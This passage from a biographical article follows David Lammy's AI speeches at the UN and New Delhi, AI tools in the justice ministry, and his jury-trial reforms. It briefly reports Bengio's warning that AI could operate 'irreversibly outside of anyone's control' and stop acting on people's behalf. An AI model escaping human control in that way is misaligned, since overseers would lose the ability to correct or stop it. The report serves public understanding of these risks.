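He then said AI would give peacekeepers real-time logistics, a better understanding of public feeling and earlier warning of violence. But it could also put new chemical and biological weapons within reach of "malign actors", spread disinformation, and power chatbots that stir up conflict. He also warned of miscalculation and unintended escalation, without saying how AI would cause them. Pakistan's defence minister described how this could happen at the same meeting, saying that AI shortens the time for decisions and so leaves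 less room for diplomacy.

Lammy's answer was "resilience", which he explained as "learning how to use these tools and embedding them safely in society". His examples were the AI Security Institute and the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that is written by independent experts and has its secretariat in Britain. He wanted new safeguards on military AI and a reaffirmation of international law. He did not propose a treaty, binding limits on developers or a halt to development.

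This was a modest answer to the problem Lammy had described. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the Safety Report, had briefed the Council before Lammy spoke. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, Bengio warned that AI might come to operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control". He called for international red lines and for technology to let countries check whether others were keeping to an agreement. Lammy's list of dangers covered misuse and human error, but not a superintelligence that stopped acting "on our behalf".

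Other speakers were also more definite. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban by 2026 on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Panama's foreign minister wanted an international regulatory framework. The American representative rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies and called concern about "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. Lammy took a position between theirs that gave Washington little to object to, which was useful after he had worked to build good relations with Trump.

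Lammy's position was also close to the Conservative one. In *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, his speech as Foreign Secretary to the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, Cleverly also warned about disinformation and weapons of mass destruction, and said he wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient. Lammy used stronger language about what was coming, but Cleverly had more to offer because he could invite governments to the AI safety summit Britain was planning for that autumn.

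#### A new Japan?

Lammy said in the speech that on current trends AI "could add the equivalent of a new Japan to world electricity consumption". The figure resembles a projection by the International Energy Agency (IEA), but he seems to have mistaken a total for an increase. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that all the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and projects that they will use about 945 TWh in 2030, slightly more than Japan's entire consumption.

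The relevant figure for Lammy's claim is the increase, 945 − 415 = 530 TWh, which is a little over half of Japan's consumption. Much of that increase is not for AI. The specialised servers that mainly run AI account for almost half of it, or about a quarter of Japan's consumption, before counting the power to cool them.

Later figures do not support Lammy's claim either. In November 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reported a newer IEA estimate of about 1,000 TWh for 2030. Only the agency's fastest scenario, which passes 1,700 TWh in 2035, adds more than Japan's electricity use, and it counts every kind of data centre. Lammy gave no date, so he was not flatly wrong, but his claim was much too strong for "current trends".

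#### The General Assembly

In the same week, Lammy delivered Britain's national statement to the General Assembly, *The United Kingdom does not stand up for one nation’s rights*, and spent more than half of it on AI. He was more hopeful here, describing an AI stethoscope that detects major heart conditions in seconds and saying leading scientists expected something like the Industrial Revolution "compressed into a decade". He also accused Russia of manipulating language models so that chatbots repeat its propaganda.

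His main concern was that poorer countries would miss the benefits of AI because investment remained concentrated. He said the remedy was to "invest, invest, invest". Britain was badly placed to give this advice because it had announced a cut to its own aid seven months earlier. He also welcomed a new UN scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a new, regular UN dialogue between governments, and he presented British AI policy as an example of progressive realism.

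### The New Delhi summit

Lammy led the British delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, together with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had started this series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a meeting about safety. Britain's main themes in New Delhi were growth, jobs and better public services, as the title of the UK government's press release, *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth* (2026), suggests. In it, Lammy promised "robust and fair safety standards" but spent more of his statement on investment. In Delhi he called Britain's trade agreement with India a "fantastic foundation" for cooperation on technology, according to Lokmat Times' *India-UK FTA, fantastic foundation* (2026).

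The development funding was less new than it looked. The government announced support for three projects:

- a hub to make AI work in 40 African languages
- a computing centre for African researchers at the University of Cape Town
- an observatory for responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia

All three belonged to AI for Development, a programme to which Britain had contributed £58 million in total. Kariuki had given the Security Council the same figure fourteen months earlier, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

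On the last day, Lammy and Narayan announced that the Alignment Project, an AI safety research fund run by the AI Security Institute, now had more than £27 million. Alignment is the effort to make advanced AI systems reliably do what people intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund, and gives no separate figure for Microsoft's. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The institute caps each grant at £1 million.

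This was the most concrete safety measure that Lammy announced, though the fund belonged to another department and had existed since the previous summer. The institute takes money from companies whose models it tests, which is a little awkward. But the grants pay outside researchers and an expert board advises the project, which reduces the risk that the companies will influence the testing.

### ChatGPT and the probation service

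Lammy's ministry was already a customer of OpenAI. On 23 October 2025, at the company's London conference, he presented an agreement that would give 2,500 ministry staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. The ministry would also be the first customer to use a new option to store its data in Britain. According to OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* (2025), a pilot had saved time on writing, legal and compliance work, research and document analysis, but the company did not publish figures with the announcement.

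Kirkwood (2025) criticised the deal in *Despite Risks, the UK’s Justice System Will Be Powered by ChatGPT*, a headline that overstates what was agreed. The agreement gave civil servants an office tool and did not bring ChatGPT into judges' decisions. But Britain would still depend on an American supplier, wherever the company stored the data.

At the same event Lammy announced that more than a thousand probation officers would receive Justice Transcribe, a tool the ministry had built. It records an officer's conversation with an offender and produces a transcript, so the officer does not have to type up handwritten notes. By June 2026 every probation officer in England and Wales had it.

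In October the ministry expected AI to save up to 240,000 days a year across the department. In June it said that Justice Transcribe alone could free "18,750 calendar days". If a calendar day means 24 hours, that is 450,000 hours, or 60,000 working days of seven and a half hours. Both figures were forecasts, but in June Lammy spoke of "thousands of days of admin work saved" as though the savings had already been measured.

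### Tools for the Crown Court

On 9 June 2026 Lammy presented his plans for AI in the criminal courts at London Tech Week, an industry conference. He hoped AI would help reduce the Crown Court backlog, which had passed 80,000 cases. The table is based on the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*.

| Tool | What it does | Users | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
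| AI legal assistants | Legal research and case analysis | Lawyers and court staff | Still to be developed, then tested outside the Crown Court |
| Listing tool | Identifies cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings | Judges | Judges planning to use it |
| Justice Transcribe | Records and transcribes meetings with offenders | Probation officers | In use across England and Wales |
| Tribunal transcription tool | Transcribes case notes | Immigration and asylum judges | On trial |

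The listing tool was most directly connected to the backlog. Listing means giving each case a courtroom and a date. If a trial collapses on the morning it is due to start because one side is not ready, the court may lose the day, so a tool that spots unready cases in advance could save a good deal of time. The legal assistants were much further off. The New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the technology as "yet to be developed", so there were no test results.

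Lammy insisted that people would remain responsible for decisions. He said AI could "augment" the work of judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers but not replace them, the Law Gazette reported. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, agreed, saying that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art". Lammy said that "we are not in a place where we want AI agents adjudicating", which left open whether they might do so in future. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, went further that month, arguing that AI should never displace human judging, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

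Administration and judgment may be harder to separate than either Lammy or Carr suggested. Carr thought that AI might eventually predict which cases would "crack", meaning end without a full trial, often because the defendant pleads guilty. Lammy's 2017 Review had found that minority defendants pleaded not guilty more often than white ones. A tool trained on past cases could pick up that pattern and schedule minority defendants' cases differently, even without data on ethnicity.

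The Review's warning about software that defendants cannot challenge also applies to the listing tool. In its June announcement, the ministry promised "clear standards for safe and ethical use" during testing, but did not mention whether defendants could see or contest the tool's output.

Lawyers broadly supported the plans but had practical objections. Andrew Thomas, vice-chair of the Criminal Bar Association, said that lawyers and judges had already got into trouble for relying on unchecked AI-drafted documents. The Justice Gap's *Justice Secretary announces plans to integrate AI into Crown Courts* (2026) likewise warned of AI inventing case citations and quotations. Thomas also worried about the ministry's budget, given its record with large computer projects such as Common Platform, the courts' troubled case-management system. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, wanted the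 ministry to publish its evaluations, and said that technology could not replace funding and court staff.

The ministry replied that it wanted the tools running as soon as possible but would put testing first, the Law Gazette reported. It had not yet confirmed a date or its partners. The reply partly addressed the fear that the ministry would move too quickly, but the ministry did not commit to publishing its results.

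Even published results might measure the wrong thing. Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, reported in August on a review which found that the justice system judged AI by its operational efficiency and not by whether it helped people with their legal problems. Lammy's figures for days saved measure efficiency too. Probation officers with fewer notes to type may well supervise offenders better, as he argued, but testing that would require counting reoffending.

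The push to bring AI into the courts continued after Lammy's dismissal in July. In September the justice minister Sarah Sackman said the courts could not remain "stuck in the analogue age" while City law firms moved ahead (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026). On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

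## Justice Secretary, dismissal and return to the backbenches, 2025–2026

Lammy took over a court system with a growing backlog. The Ministry of Justice counted 78,329 open Crown Court cases at the end of June 2025, and judges were setting some trial dates for 2029 or later. Anderson (2026), in *Court reform and the future of jury trials*, put the backlog at twice its level before the pandemic. It kept growing under Lammy, and by June 2026 it was nearly 81,000, about 3% more than a year earlier, with almost a third of the cases waiting for a year or longer, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026).

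The prisons were also close to full, with about 87,000 inmates. Lammy's predecessor, Shabana Mahmood, had introduced a Sentencing Bill a few days before he arrived, and he saw it into law in January 2026. Under the new law, courts normally suspend prison sentences of a year or less, so offenders go to prison only if they break the conditions or offend again. Many prisoners who behave well can also leave after a third of their sentence. These changes meant more offenders would be supervised in the community, which helps explain why the ministry was so keen to cut probation officers' paperwork.

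### The mistaken releases

On 24 October 2025 staff at Chelmsford prison released Hadush Kebatu, an Ethiopian asylum seeker whose sexual offences in Epping had set off protests outside a hotel that summer. They should have handed him to immigration officials for deportation. Police found him in London two days later and the government deported him the same week.

Lammy told MPs on 27 October that he had introduced the strongest release checks ever used in prisons. Governors now had to work through a checklist the evening before each release. He also appointed Dame Lynne Owens, a former head of the National Crime Agency, to investigate.

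Two days after that statement, Wandsworth prison mistakenly released Brahim Kaddour-Cherif, an Algerian sex offender. The police did not learn of it until 4 November. On 3 November a court sentenced William Smith to 45 months for fraud, but Wandsworth released him the same day because court staff had wrongly recorded the sentence as suspended. Smith gave himself up on 6 November, and police caught Kaddour-Cherif the next day.

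Lammy stood in for Starmer at Prime Minister's Questions on 5 November, while Kaddour-Cherif was still at large. James Cartlidge, the Conservative shadow defence secretary, asked him repeatedly whether prisons had released any other asylum-seeking offender by mistake since Kebatu. Lammy knew about Kaddour-Cherif but would not answer, and told Cartlidge to "get a grip, man". News of Kaddour-Cherif's release broke soon after the session ended.

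He later explained that he had not had all the details and did not want to mislead the House. This had some merit, because Kaddour-Cherif had overstayed a visitor's visa and was not an asylum seeker, so a plain "no" would have been literally true but badly misleading. But Lammy could have told MPs that a prisoner was missing and that he would return with the facts. Because he did not, he appeared to be concealing an error by prison staff.

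Mistaken releases from prisons in England and Wales had already risen before Lammy became Justice Secretary, from 115 in the year to March 2024 to 262 in the year to March 2025. On 11 November he told MPs that there had been 91 from April to October. That was 13 a month, compared with nearly 22 a month in the previous year. He promised up to £10 million for technology to help staff who were still working out release dates largely on paper. On 2 December he disclosed another 12 mistaken releases in about three weeks. That period is too short to establish a trend, but the new checklist had not stopped the errors.

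Lammy's most visible duty as deputy was standing in for Starmer at Prime Minister's Questions. He did so again in January 2026, when Starmer was in China, and in July, shortly before both men left office.

### How a case reaches a jury

Every criminal case in England and Wales starts in a magistrates' court, and where it goes next depends on the type of offence. Magistrates keep the least serious cases, such as most motoring offences, and send the most serious, including murder and rape, to the Crown Court. There, a jury of twelve reaches a verdict if the defendant pleads not guilty, and the judge passes any sentence.

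The argument over Lammy's plan concerned the large group in between, called "either-way" offences because either court can try them. They include theft, burglary, and many assaults and drug offences. If the defendant pleads not guilty, the magistrates first decide whether the case is too serious for them, given that they can normally impose no more than 12 months in prison. If they send it to the Crown Court, the defendant gets a jury. If they offer to keep it, the defendant can still choose trial in the Crown Court, so a person accused of a fairly small theft can insist on a jury.

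### The plan to restrict juries

Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge whom Mahmood had asked to review the criminal courts, reported in July 2025. He proposed a new kind of Crown Court trial, before a judge and two magistrates, for either-way cases likely to bring a sentence of three years or less.

Lammy first considered going much further than Leveson. The plan in a ministry memo leaked in November 2025 would have kept juries for murder, rape, manslaughter and cases of special public interest, and given judges sitting alone most cases with likely sentences of up to five years. The policy he announced on 2 December lowered the limit to the three years Leveson had recommended, but left out the two magistrates Leveson had wanted to sit with the judge.

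Under Lammy's plan, defendants in either-way cases could not have chosen how they were tried. Magistrates, with power to pass longer sentences than before, would first decide whether to keep the case. If they sent it to the Crown Court, a judge there would estimate the likely sentence on conviction. If the estimate was more than three years, the defendant would have a jury. Otherwise, a judge alone would reach the verdict and give reasons for it.

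The Courts and Tribunals Bill, which Lammy introduced on 25 February 2026, put this into legislation. The legal reform charity JUSTICE listed the ways it thought the Bill went beyond Leveson's recommendations. The list includes judge-only trials for complex fraud, which by the charity's own account Leveson had recommended, but the charity was right about the bigger changes. The table compares those changes with the version that Lammy's successor, Alex Norris, adopted in October.

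| | Leveson, July 2025 | Lammy's Bill, February 2026 | Norris's version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-way cases in the Crown Court with a likely sentence of three years or less | Judge and two magistrates | Judge alone | Jury |
| Right to elect Crown Court trial | Abolished for offences with a maximum of two years or less | Abolished | Abolished |
| Longest sentence magistrates can pass | 12 months | 18 months, with power to go to 24 | 18 months, with power to go to 24 |
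| Long and technical fraud cases | Judge alone | Judge alone | Judge alone |

The Bill would also end the automatic right to a full rehearing in the Crown Court after a conviction by magistrates. A defendant would need permission to appeal, and the Crown Court would consider only the issues it had given permission for. These limits on appeals matter more once magistrates try more serious cases and pass longer sentences.

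The ministry expected a judge sitting alone to need about a fifth less time than a jury trial, because nobody has to select jurors, explain the law to them or wait for them to agree, though the judge has to write a reasoned verdict. That saving applies only to the trials that change, so if they take up a tenth of the Crown Court's time, the overall saving is 2%. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated in January 2026 that judge-only trials would save less than 2% of the court's time and the whole package between 7% and 10%, with most of the gain coming from moving work to the magistrates.

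### The case against, and Lammy's answers

Barristers said Lammy had misidentified the cause of the delays. The Bar Council and the Criminal Bar Association blamed years of underfunding, which had left courtrooms empty, lawyers in short supply and trials held up by contractors delivering prisoners late. In December nearly 40 Labour MPs, led by Karl Turner, a backbencher and former barrister, wrote to Starmer opposing the plan.

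Critics could also quote Lammy himself. In June 2020, when he was shadow justice secretary and the pandemic had closed courts, he wrote that "criminal trials without juries are a bad idea". His 2017 Review had found that juries convicted defendants of different ethnic groups at almost the same rate, and praised juries for this.

Lammy replied that circumstances had changed since 2020 because the backlog had roughly doubled. He pointed out that Magna Carta, which defenders of juries quoted, also forbids delaying justice, and that victims who wait for years often give up on their cases. He stressed that juries would still try the most serious offences and that magistrates already heard most criminal cases without a jury.

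These are fair answers to the charge that he was abolishing an ancient right, but they are weaker against the Review, which had attributed juries' even verdicts to deliberation. Leveson's panel of three would have kept some deliberation, whereas a single judge decides alone. Lammy could reply that judges give written reasons, which can be challenged, while juries give none. But the Review had no comparable evidence on verdicts by judges alone, and the uneven verdicts it did find, against minority women, came from magistrates, whom he now proposed to give more work.

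In a report on 10 June 2026, the Commons Justice Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, warned that black people might come to trust the courts even less if defendants could no longer insist on a jury, according to the Morning Star's *Cuts to jury trials could have ‘far-reaching’ effect on race relations*. In 2022, 26% of black defendants elected Crown Court trial, against 15% of white defendants. Lammy's Bill would remove a choice that distrustful defendants were using, although his own Review had drawn attention to this distrust.

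### The Bill in Parliament

The Bill passed its second reading, the first Commons debate on its principles, on 10 March 2026. A committee of MPs then examined it in detail until 28 April. On the last day, the committee rejected a proposed new clause by 8 votes to 6, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 29* records. The clause would have required the Lord Chancellor to review, after one year and after three years, how one section of the Bill affected ethnic minorities and white people from poorer households. This requirement was close in spirit to the Review's "explain or reform".

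The Bill was likely to be harder to get through the House of Lords. By convention, peers do not block measures promised in the governing party's manifesto. Labour's 2024 manifesto had not mentioned these proposals, so the convention would not protect the Bill, as the legal blogger obiterj (2026) noted. The Bill had not completed its Commons stages when Lammy lost his job in July.

Norris, who replaced Lammy, abandoned the general plan for judge-only trials on 4 October, saying he had "heard the strength of feeling" about them. *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says* (Lithgow, 2026) reports that he also said they would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed down the other reforms. His decision is easy to understand because, by the Institute for Government's estimate, the part that had caused most of the anger offered little of the saving.

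The Bar Council and the Justice Committee welcomed the decision, but the committee wanted ministers to show that they could expand the magistrates' courts enough to meet demand, according to Scottish Legal News' *Westminster’s Justice Committee welcomes defeat of juryless trials*. The courts' capacity still matters because Norris had kept most of Lammy's Bill. If the Bill becomes law, many defendants will still lose the chance of a jury, since magistrates will be able to keep more serious cases and defendants will no longer be able to refuse trial there.

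The committee's warning about black defendants concerned the right to elect, so it applies to Norris's version as much as to Lammy's. The Ministry of Justice said the change would stop "criminals accused of relatively minor crimes" from gaming the system, though no court has yet convicted these defendants. Norris did promise that the Bill would include a commitment to consider its effects on ethnic minorities, with an independent reviewer in charge. Government MPs had voted down a similar idea in April.

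The amended Bill passed its third reading in the Commons on 13 October by 301 votes to 193. All 301 votes in favour came from Labour MPs, and only two Labour MPs voted against, according to *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) on Ayes and Noes, a website that tracks Commons votes. The Bill went to the Lords the next day. According to UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), peers debated its principles on 27 October, went through it in committee on 10 and 16 November and reached the report stage, when they can amend it again, on 1 December. It still needs a third reading in the Lords, and the Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make.

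### Dismissal and after

Starmer resigned in June 2026. Lammy had served under him for six years, in opposition and in government. Lammy endorsed Andy Burnham in the contest to succeed Starmer.

Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July and, despite the endorsement, dismissed Lammy the same day. He gave the justice department to Norris and left the post of Deputy Prime Minister vacant. The dismissal probably did not reflect a general rejection of Lammy's court reforms. Norris dropped the jury plan eleven weeks later, but the government kept the rest of the Bill and kept Sarah Sackman, who had worked on it with Lammy, as courts minister.

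Lammy remained MP for Tottenham and returned to the backbenches for the first time since 2020. In November 2026 he called on Labour to promise to take Britain back into the EU, which he had ruled out as shadow Foreign Secretary. He no longer had to defend the party's line, and he returned to a position close to the one he held before 2020.
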